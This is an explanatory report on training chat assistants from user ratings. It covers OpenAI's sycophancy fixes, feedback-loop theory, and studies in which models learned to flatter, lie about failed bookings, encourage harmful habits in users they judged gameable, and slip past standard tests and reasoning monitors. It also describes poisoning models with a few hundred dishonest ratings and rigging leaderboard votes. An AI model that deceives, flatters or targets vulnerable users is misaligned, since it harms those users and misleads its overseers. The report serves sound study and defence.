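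In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That is a good reason to investigate answers that get a thumbs-down, but a weaker reason to train a model to get more thumbs-up, since users approved of the flattering answers. A company could accept OpenAI's reason and still keep the ratings out of the reward, as Meta did with its social characters.

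Training without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not eliminate sycophancy, because annotators also favour agreement and models show some sycophancy before any training on preferences. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned Goldman that training a model directly against sycophancy could backfire, because the company might only teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

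### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it uses their feedback;
- change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
- test for sycophancy before each release;
- block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if A/B tests look good;
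- let more users try models before release, in some cases through an opt-in "alpha" phase;
- explain even subtle updates, including their known limitations;
- give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

It did not promise to stop using thumbs as a reward.

The clearest change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company graded GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the grades as a reward. In a test on a fixed set of messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, and its reasoning model scored 0.040.

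OpenAI also looked for sycophancy in random samples of answers from early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with GPT-5's fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This check improves the release process, because in April the A/B tests had shown only whether users liked the model. OpenAI does not say whether the grader that supplied the reward also did the final scoring. If it did, part of the measured drop may be sycophancy that the grader can't recognise, which is the danger Adler described.

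The fast model also gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o. OpenAI had worked on factual errors separately, so this gain is not evidence for or against thumbs ratings.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now gives more weight to long-term satisfaction. When it described GPT-5's training, it did not disclose how much weight it gave users' ratings or provide a measure of satisfaction over time. Users' preferences still directly influenced ChatGPT through the router, which decides which model should answer a message. OpenAI continuously trained the router on how often users preferred the answers, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

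OpenAI also faced commercial pressure to please users. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer model was not connecting with people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Whether users came back daily was one of the measures on which HH had done well. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.

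That same month, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to its default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update reduced answers that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also added release tests for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on the assistant.

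An August 2026 release shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting results. The company's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives results from simulated conversations in which a difficult user tries to draw out harmful answers. Scores are the share of the model's messages that followed OpenAI's safety policies.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
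| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

Only the fall in the self-harm score since June was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, because tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers on any of the three topics, and said it would investigate the difference. As in April 2025, reassuring results from live use outweighed a warning from another source. But this time the live tests counted bad answers rather than satisfied users, which makes them much better evidence. The model also still did better on self-harm than the May version.

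### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. Users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. They organised under the hashtag #Keep4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that they valued GPT-4o's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users.

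Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the removal. About a third described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion*. People who post in protest are probably more attached than most, so these figures don't describe GPT-4o's users in general.

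On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure covers all ChatGPT users, the share among those who could choose GPT-4o was higher, because free users could not. With hundreds of millions of daily users, 0.1% would still be hundreds of thousands of people.

More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, and several wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI mention the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). Protesters, who had 15 days' notice, accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust" and of failing to give the "plenty of notice" it had promised (#keep4o movement, 2026, *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*). Some users tried to build their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT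 users are building DIY versions*).

According to OpenAI, the users who protested said that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and style and needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. The protests therefore don't show that these users wanted to be misled. OpenAI says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with more personality and with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. In principle this is a sensible response, because an assistant can be warm without endorsing everything the user says. Whether it works depends on how the warmer models behave when a user is wrong.

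### How newer models score

GPT-5.2 Instant, one of those warmer models, did well in an outside test. *AI Psychosis in Context* (2026) gave five models the same conversation with a user whose delusions steadily escalated, varying how much of the earlier conversation each model was given. Human raters judged the models' answers to worrying messages. GPT-5.2 Instant and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were low-risk, while GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were high-risk. With a longer history, the high-risk models tended to get worse, while the low-risk ones intervened more strongly. OpenAI had therefore responded to requests for warmth without bringing back GPT-4o's behaviour, at least in this severe case. The test doesn't show whether the model also avoids milder flattery, such as praising a poor business plan.

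An earlier test, Spiral-Bench, simulated 30 conversations with a trusting, easily influenced user. The Decoder reported in 2025 that GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, both scored over 86 points, compared with 22.4 for a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Since o3 did about as well as GPT-5, the new sycophancy reward can't be the only way to get a good score.

Companies' own figures for more recent models are less helpful. In June 2026 Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A company can also push a model too far towards discouraging people. OpenAI's August 2026 report on ChatGPT's default models has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives no separate sycophancy score in its sections on safety, factual errors and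 alignment. It reports improvements in emotional reliance and in how honestly the model describes its own work, which are related problems, but a model could improve on both and still praise a bad idea.

Both reports describe a safer way to use feedback. OpenAI collects conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and tests new models on them. In the August release, a grading model with web access checked the answers for errors, so a new model could not pass just by pleasing users. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of factual errors on these conversations was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The test may favour newer models because it is made up of earlier models' failures, and even an earlier model might not repeat every mistake on a second attempt. But the error rate fell by about as much on two sets of prompts that OpenAI had not chosen from users' reports,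 so most of the improvement is probably real.

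## How does each update change the next round of feedback?

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many of the people who complained had grown used to the older model and judged the new one against it. An update changes what users expect, and can also change who stays, what they ask and who rates the answers. The company then trains its next model on those users' reactions, and this feedback loop can strengthen a bias even if each round of training works as intended.

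Researchers have studied these feedback loops through proofs, simulations and short experiments. Little direct evidence comes from deployed assistants, and no published experiment seems to have followed an assistant and its users through several updates.

### How the mix of ratings can shift

A hypothetical assistant has 10,000 users, each of whom gets one answer. The 80% who prefer candour rate 1% of their answers, and the 20% who prefer flattery rate 3% of theirs. The table shows what happens to the ratings if the users who prefer candour change their behaviour after an update.

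| Situation | Ratings from users who prefer candour | Ratings from users who prefer flattery | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 60 | 43% |
| The first group rates half as often | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| Half of the first group leaves | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| The first group rates twice as often | 160 | 60 | 27% |

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, and the fifth who prefer flattery supply 43% of the ratings. If the company trains on these ratings, the next model may flatter people a little more. Some users who prefer candour then lose interest in giving feedback, which halves that group's rating rate. Users who prefer flattery now supply 60% of the ratings, although nobody's preferences have changed. The mix of ratings would be the same if half of the users who prefer candour had left, but the company would be much more likely to notice 4,000 missing users than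 40 missing ratings.

The last row shows that the loop can also correct itself. If flattery annoys people enough that they complain, their share of the ratings goes up. Something like this happened in April 2025, when GPT-4o's flattery was too obvious to ignore. Milder flattery is probably more dangerous in this respect, because people may put up with it or gradually stop using the assistant without complaining.

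A company can check for such a shift by following the same users over time. Without that check, a trend in the ratings is hard to interpret. One example is the rise in risky conversations that *Who's in Charge?* found among rated Claude chats.

The questions people ask can shift too. If an assistant gives poor answers about tax, people may stop asking it about tax. The company then gets fewer complaints on the subject and has less material for improving the answers.

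### When interests run to extremes

The theory of these loops comes from recommender systems, the programs that choose videos, articles or products for each user. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, proved when repeated exposure to an item drives a person's interest in it to an extreme. Let $\mu_t$ be the person's interest after the system has shown the item $t$ times, with positive values for liking and negative ones for dislike. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two outcomes:

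- interest is weakly degenerate if it is certain to pass any limit, however large, sooner or later, even if it then comes back;
- interest is strongly degenerate if it moves away without limit and doesn't come back.

Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneracy only requires some level of interest above which the next exposure always has a chance of raising interest, and below which the next exposure always has a chance of lowering it. Even a score that goes up or down by one with each toss of a fair coin meets this requirement.

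Strong degeneracy also requires that no single exposure changes interest by more than a fixed amount, and that people who already strongly like or dislike an item come, on average, to feel that way more strongly. The coin-toss score has no such tendency to move further from zero, so it keeps returning there.

These proofs are about an item that the system never stops showing. They don't establish that real people's interests follow such rules, and Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody can observe interests directly. Jiang and colleagues also cite studies of real news and social media sites that found conflicting results.

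They then ran a simulation in which a system repeatedly chose five items out of 100 to show to a user. For about half the items, the user's interest rose slightly after a click and fell slightly without one. For the rest, it did the opposite. Four of the five methods tested soon kept choosing much the same few items. The user's interests drifted most slowly under the fifth method, random choice, because it showed each item only about 5% of the time.

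A less drastic remedy is random exploration, in which the system sometimes shows items other than the predicted favourites. A lot of exploration slowed the drift. But a little sped it up when the system had perfect information about the user's interests, because the system found items that captured the user's interest faster than the original favourites did. A steady supply of new items helped more, and with some methods it stopped the drift, because the system no longer had to keep showing the same items.

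An assistant could explore by sometimes giving an answer that its user-signal model doesn't favour and asking for a rating. The company would at least learn how people now react to a more candid style. New items are a less promising remedy for an assistant. Users ask new questions every day, but the assistant can flatter them in any answer, so flattery is like an item that the system never stops showing.

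### What repeated training does to a model

A language model can enter a feedback loop even when its parameters aren't updated. Pan and colleagues described this in 2024 as in-context reward hacking, in which a model causes harmful side effects while pursuing a goal over many steps. For example, an agent that writes social media posts and can see which ones got the most replies might make each post more provocative than the last. The loop ends when the agent loses access to its earlier results.

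Updates can carry the effect from one model to the next. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the company trains the next model on those picks, and users' tastes move towards whatever the model produces. Let $m_t$ be the share of the model's output that is of a particular type in round $t$. In the next round the share is

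$$m_{t+1} = f\, a_t\, m_t + (1-f)\, m_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the training data that users picked. The rest is reference data from outside the loop, such as human writing, and the type makes up a fixed share $m_{\text{ref}}$ of it. The factor $a_t$ is above 1 if the type's share of users' picks is larger than its share of the output, and below 1 if it is smaller.

Wei and colleagues proved that if the company trains only on users' picks ($f = 1$), a type that starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and users' tastes will take over completely. With enough reference data, the system settles on the same mix wherever it started.

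The proof's guarantee holds only if users' picks make up a very small share of the training data. By Wei and colleagues' formula, that share must be below 0.3% if users would choose the most appealing possible output over the least appealing one 88% of the time. This is a worst-case limit, and a much larger share was safe in their experiments.

Those experiments used simulated users and an image generator that could draw ten kinds of picture. When the users preferred aeroplanes and the model trained only on their picks, aeroplanes went from about 10% of its output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they preferred cats, cats dominated the output instead. With 90% reference data, the ten kinds stayed roughly equal in both cases. With 50%, the four kinds the researchers wanted to protect fell to 6–8% each.

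Changes in users' tastes had little effect on this result, because their tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. The takeover came mostly from repeatedly selecting the same favourites, so a company could have this problem even if its users' tastes never changed.

The model the company starts from in each round also matters. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave small models traits such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained them to prefer the latest model's answers to the original model's (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026). When each round continued from the previous model, the traits reliably grew stronger, sometimes to an extreme. The growth mostly stopped when each round started again from the original model, even though the training answers still came from the latest model.

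This was a laboratory test without users. Roe and colleagues assumed that people would always prefer the newest answers, and they didn't include sycophancy in this part of the study. Still, the test suggests an easy precaution. Nie and colleagues describe training Meta's characters from Llama 3.1, which may have limited the build-up of unwanted behavior. Cursor's five-hour cycle seems closer to the riskier arrangement.

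The assistant writes the answers that the next reward model learns from, so updating the reward model doesn't necessarily correct its mistakes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows mathematically that standard training doesn't account for this influence. The assistant learns to give poor answers that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those answers then reinforces the reward model's mistakes. Penalizing the assistant's influence over the reward model prevented this in simple simulations and with a language model of 1 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that mistakes are reinforced this way in a live product. Meta's reward models predicted later data poorly, but that could have many causes.

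### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that assistants and their users can lead each other to false beliefs. An assistant learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them. The users mistake the repetition for independent confirmation of an opinion that was partly their own, and they express it more confidently. The next model then learns from what they say.

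Their proof concerns $N-1$ people and one assistant, who all try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps getting new evidence, but they also listen to one another. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the assistant gives to each person's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the assistant's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. When beliefs pass from the people to the assistant and back again, their total weight is multiplied by

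$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this value is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the echoed beliefs grow faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

In the theorem, "wrong" only means not exactly right. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the error, and a group that gathered plenty of good evidence early might end up close to the truth. The proof also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

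The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small GPT-4.1 model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy read all their opinions and advised them. On each of four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. None of the models were retrained, and language models may defer to an adviser more readily than people do.

Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of user conversations from WildChat, whose operators switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 four times that year. The researchers had the data to test three of these switches. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. But over the whole year, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active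 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred. Even a real drop would not prove a loop, because a new version might narrow the topics people write about even if it hadn't learned from earlier users. Less varied messages also don't show that users share a false belief.

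### What users come to expect

There is better evidence that an assistant's style affects its users over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. They randomly assigned each person a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

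People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. The feeling was stronger from the start with the sycophantic chatbot and grew faster, but people didn't find the conversations more helpful over time. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one.

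If people get used to feeling understood, they may give lower ratings to a more candid replacement model. The complaints about GPT-5 fit this explanation. But the experiment covers only half of the feedback loop, since no participant switched chatbots partway through and no model learned from people's reactions.

People's preferences also change for other reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's stated preferences shifted between sessions, and that for some people, models trained on their earlier answers became less accurate over time. A company therefore needs a comparison group before it can attribute a change in its ratings to its own updates.

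### An experiment that would test the loop

Existing studies are poorly suited to this question. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that randomised trials can identify causes, but they usually last only weeks and participants drop out. Records of real use cover longer periods, but they don't show what caused a change, and companies hold most of them. Simulated users tend to behave less realistically as the simulation goes on.

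Ordinary A/B tests don't measure how a series of updates affects the same people. Meta's, for example, lasted a week and compared each version with the one before. Engagement with the characters grew over the whole period, but Nie and colleagues note that model updates don't account for all of the growth.

A company could learn more by randomly dividing willing users into three groups for six months or so:

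- one group keeps the current model;
- another gets regular updates trained without user feedback;
- the third gets the same updates, but with user feedback included in the training.

The first group would show how much people change while the model stays the same. Comparing the other two would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of other improvements, which comparing old and new models can't do alone.

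Everyone would rate the same set of answers at the start and again at the end, some candid and some flattering, without knowing which model wrote them. If individuals in the third group shifted toward flattery more than those in the second, feedback training would have changed their tastes. If their tastes stayed the same but the mix of everyday ratings shifted, as in the example with 10,000 users, the cause would be a change in who rates. The company would also have to survey people who stopped using the assistant, since they might have disliked the updates most.

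Finally, the company could train a separate reward model on each group's everyday ratings and have all three score the same answers. If the third group's model favoured flattery most, that would be direct evidence that one round of feedback had biased the next.

The experiment would be expensive, and the company would have to fix serious safety faults in all three groups, including the one on the old model. The groups would also have to be large, because so few answers get a rating. Qiu and colleagues think companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run randomised studies like this.

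OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying users until February 2026, which left some people on an older model for months. But those users had chosen GPT-4o, often because they loved it, so they can't serve as a comparison group for everyone else.

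## Can the feedback be gamed, by the model or by users?

Laboratory tests with small models have shown that both models and users can game feedback. A model trained to earn good ratings from simulated users learned to lie to them and encourage dangerous habits, and it could learn to target only the few users who would reward this behaviour. In a separate study, a few hundred dishonest ratings were enough to make a model favour false statements. These tests don't show how often either happens in real products.

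### What a model learned from simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. In most of the tests, another copy of the Llama model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on these with KTO, and repeated the process with the new model. They tried this in four settings.

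| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user has a harmful habit, such as gambling, and wants a reason to continue | To encourage the habit |
| Bookings | The user wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see this | To say that the booking had worked, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
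| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

One simulated therapy user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of selling medicines from work. The trained model called the plan clever and told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

Before this training, the model agreed too readily about politics and sometimes gave bad advice, but otherwise behaved well. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. KTO can only learn from answers the model writes, so the behaviour probably grew from small differences between answers. If a slightly more encouraging answer gets a better rating, the model starts the next round a little more encouraging.

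The results also held beyond Llama and KTO. Three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, became more harmful. Models trained simply to imitate the best-rated conversations did too, though more slowly and less reliably.

The booking result differs from ordinary sycophancy because the model misled users about an event they could not see, so even sensible users could be fooled. But in the therapy setting, many real users would presumably object to a therapist who encouraged their gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which only some of the therapy users rewarded answers that encouraged gambling.

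### How the model found the susceptible users

The researchers called users "gameable" if harmful answers could win good ratings from them. The model received notes about each user, as it might from a memory feature, and these suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

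An example with invented ratings shows why this pays.

| User | Rating if the assistant encourages the habit | Rating if it advises against the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable (2%) | 9 | 5 |
| Other (98%) | 2 | 8 |

An assistant that advises everyone against the habit gets an average rating of 7.94, and one that encourages everyone gets 2.14. One that encourages only the gameable users gets 8.02, the highest possible average. A company that watched the average would see a rise of 0.08 points and have no reason for concern. Training can still pick up the difference, because the encouraging answers to gameable users are the best rated of all.

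The assistant doesn't need to be certain who is gameable. If $p$ is the chance that a particular user is, encouragement earns more when

$$9p + 2(1-p) > 5p + 8(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is above 60%. Any clue that raises the chance above that level is enough.

Williams and colleagues tested several kinds of clues to which users were gameable, using equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one test, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, there were no notes and both groups sent the same opening messages, so the model had to judge from the users' replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20% of those with other users, who would never have rewarded the harmful answers.

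In a post about the research, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if only a tiny part of its training data mentions the city. If they are right, a large service is more exposed than a small one, because 2% of a million rated conversations would supply 20,000 examples to learn from.

Annotators are harder to target in this way than users, whose messages and saved memories reveal much more about them. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share.

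### Why common safety tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first adds a hint such as "I think the answer is..." to quiz questions and measures whether the model's accuracy changes. The second measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work. In the toxicity test, the model finishes 400 sentences, 25 times each.

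Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. The test questions contained no sign that the user was gameable, so they didn't trigger the behavior the model had learned.

The behaviour carried over to some other situations. For example, the model trained to give risky advice also lied about bookings, although its training had not included making them. Williams and colleagues concluded that the tests were at fault, and that a company needs to examine conversations like those it trained on. A reader of their post suggested repeating the standard tests with a gameable user's notes included. The researchers expected this to reveal more of the harm and thought it would be practical to do regularly with real users' saved memories, but they doubted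 that it would find everything.

Broad tests are no more dependable for newer models. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments, including negotiations and agent work, and ranked the models in each environment by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, so a model that behaves well in a negotiation may still mislead people elsewhere.

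Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write private notes before answering, it usually wrote that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, and the model wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Such notes don't necessarily reveal how a model reached its answer, and the researchers had used an extreme prompt to get detailed notes. But a monitor that looked only for openly stated bad intentions would have missed most of these cases.

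### Two remedies and where they backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding more safety training, mixing examples from public datasets of safe and unsafe answers into each round. This reduced the harm slightly in some settings but did little in therapy, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. Presumably, the model could satisfy both the safety examples and the user feedback by answering ordinary requests safely and encouraging gameable users.

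Safety training also improved the therapy model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. A company that relied on those tests would have thought the training had worked.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) returned to the therapy, advice and politics settings, again with gameable users. It found that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment is designed. Safety training that succeeds in one test may therefore fail in a different product.

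The second remedy was to filter the training data, using GPT-4o-mini to reject conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried versions of the filter based on a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, as well as one that added the rejected answers to the thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case and none solved the problem.

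Filtering with the judge failed in two ways. In therapy and politics, the judge recognised most of the harmful answers, but the model learned to give them anyway. By the end of the therapy training, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated from the examples that passed. If mildly approving answers consistently get better ratings than firm ones, the model can learn that more approval is better and give answers more approving than any it was trained on.

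In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users might never recognise this kind of nudge, whereas they would soon have discovered a false confirmation. The judge let these harmful answers through even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions stated that the user couldn't and that hiding an error was deceptive.

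The same judge could be more useful for checking answers before users see them. It would have blocked most of the harmful answers in therapy and politics, and a blocked answer does no damage even if the model has learned to write it. But every message would need an extra check, and the judge wouldn't have stopped the nudges about bookings.

The delayed ratings that Liang and colleagues propose would also help with some of these cases. A customer who arrives at a hotel and finds no reservation will not rate the assistant well, but one who was persuaded to stay at home may remain satisfied.

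### Were the simulated users realistic?

The obvious objection is that real users and tools don't behave this way. Few people would thank a therapist for encouraging them to steal, and real booking tools don't fail every time. In the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly, a pattern Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

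They reply that only a few real users need to behave this way. Some people like having their opinions confirmed, some rate an answer before its harm appears, and users can't object to failures they can't see. The model learned to target 2% of users, so the argument holds even if the other 98% give excellent feedback.

This is a good answer to the objection about how many people are gameable, but it deals less well with two other differences from real products. The simulated users rated every response, and the researchers kept the clearest examples, whereas real ratings are scarce and often accidental. User approval was also the only reward in the main experiments. Companies normally combine it with other rewards, which might prevent the behaviour, but the disappointing results of the safety training are a reason not to assume so.

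*Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, in about one in 300 real Claude conversations. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more likely the conversation was to risk distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions. The study confirms that a large service has many users in a fragile state, and that their messages often reveal it. It doesn't show that Claude had learned to target anyone, and vulnerable users don't necessarily reward harmful answers.

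Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user reactions, including Chai, a companion app. This at most suggests that the training contributed. Companion apps attract lonely people and are designed to be agreeable, so such cases might have happened without it.

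The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is better evidence that training with simulated users can produce a model that misleads real users. But their chatbot misled people in general, and the experiment didn't test whether the chatbot could identify the susceptible ones.

Researchers now have better ways to measure manipulation of real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or choices. They didn't test learning from ratings, but a company could run similar experiments before and after training a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, paying particular attention to users the model might recognise as susceptible.

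### How a few users can steer a shared model

Users can also deliberately misuse the system. An early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and that was supposed to learn from talking to people. Within a day, a small group of hostile users had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay would repeat text on request, which produced some of the worst posts, so the episode is only partly an example of learning.

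Users can game thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings even though they can't write the assistant's answers. They choose the request, which affects what the assistant is likely to write, and they can then approve only the answers that suit them. If the company trains on those ratings, the assistant becomes more likely to produce the approved content, perhaps even when someone else asks a differently worded question. Because everyone uses the same model, one person's ratings can affect the answers others get.

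In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked the results on another model of similar size. Their simulated attacker could only send requests and rate the answers. The researchers mixed 200 dishonest ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train the model with KTO. The table shows how often the trained model chose or wrote the attacker's content.

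| What the dishonest ratings promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Code with a security flaw | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a company that checked only general ability would not have noticed a problem.

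On open-ended questions, which are closer to real use, the model mostly did not repeat the false facts. Even in a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them dishonest, false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was much easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write both safe and unsafe code, so the ratings only had to change which it tended to produce. Attackers may therefore pose a more immediate danger by bringing out bad behavior a model is already capable of than by teaching it new falsehoods.

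Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time in the multiple-choice test. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the dishonest ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. So the number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share, and Williams and colleagues make the same argument about gameable users.

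The conditions in this test were far from those of a commercial assistant. Dishonest ratings made up at least 1% of the total, whereas 100 of them in a training set of a million would be 0.01%. The models were small, and the ratings were not filtered before training. The training method also made a difference. With DPO, the multiple-choice figure for the invented animal was only 11%, although Hillel and colleagues describe the effect as comparable with KTO's. They could not test the private safeguards of commercial systems, but they warned the major companies.

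### Votes on public rankings

Public rankings of models face a similar problem. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking, a visitor sends a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. It hides the models' names to stop people from voting for a favourite company.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that this anonymity was weak. Simple statistics about the words in an answer could show whether a particular model had written it, with over 95% accuracy for most models. The researchers then used records of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking.

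| Change in the simulated ranking | Dishonest votes needed | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th place to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving the fifth-placed model up one place took fewer than 1% as many votes as the 47,703 it already had. Neighbouring models had very similar scores, so a relatively small number of votes could reverse their order. Models near the bottom had far fewer votes and were easier to move. The attacker needs many more requests than votes because the site picks models at random, and the model the attacker wants rarely appears.

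All of this took place in a simulation. Chatbot Arena already had protection against automated voting, and when the study came out, its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. They had learned of the weakness in August 2024 and worked with the researchers on further defences.

### What the defences cost

No defence can stop an attacker who is willing to hire enough real people, so the practical aim is to make an attack expensive. The leaderboard researchers express the cost as

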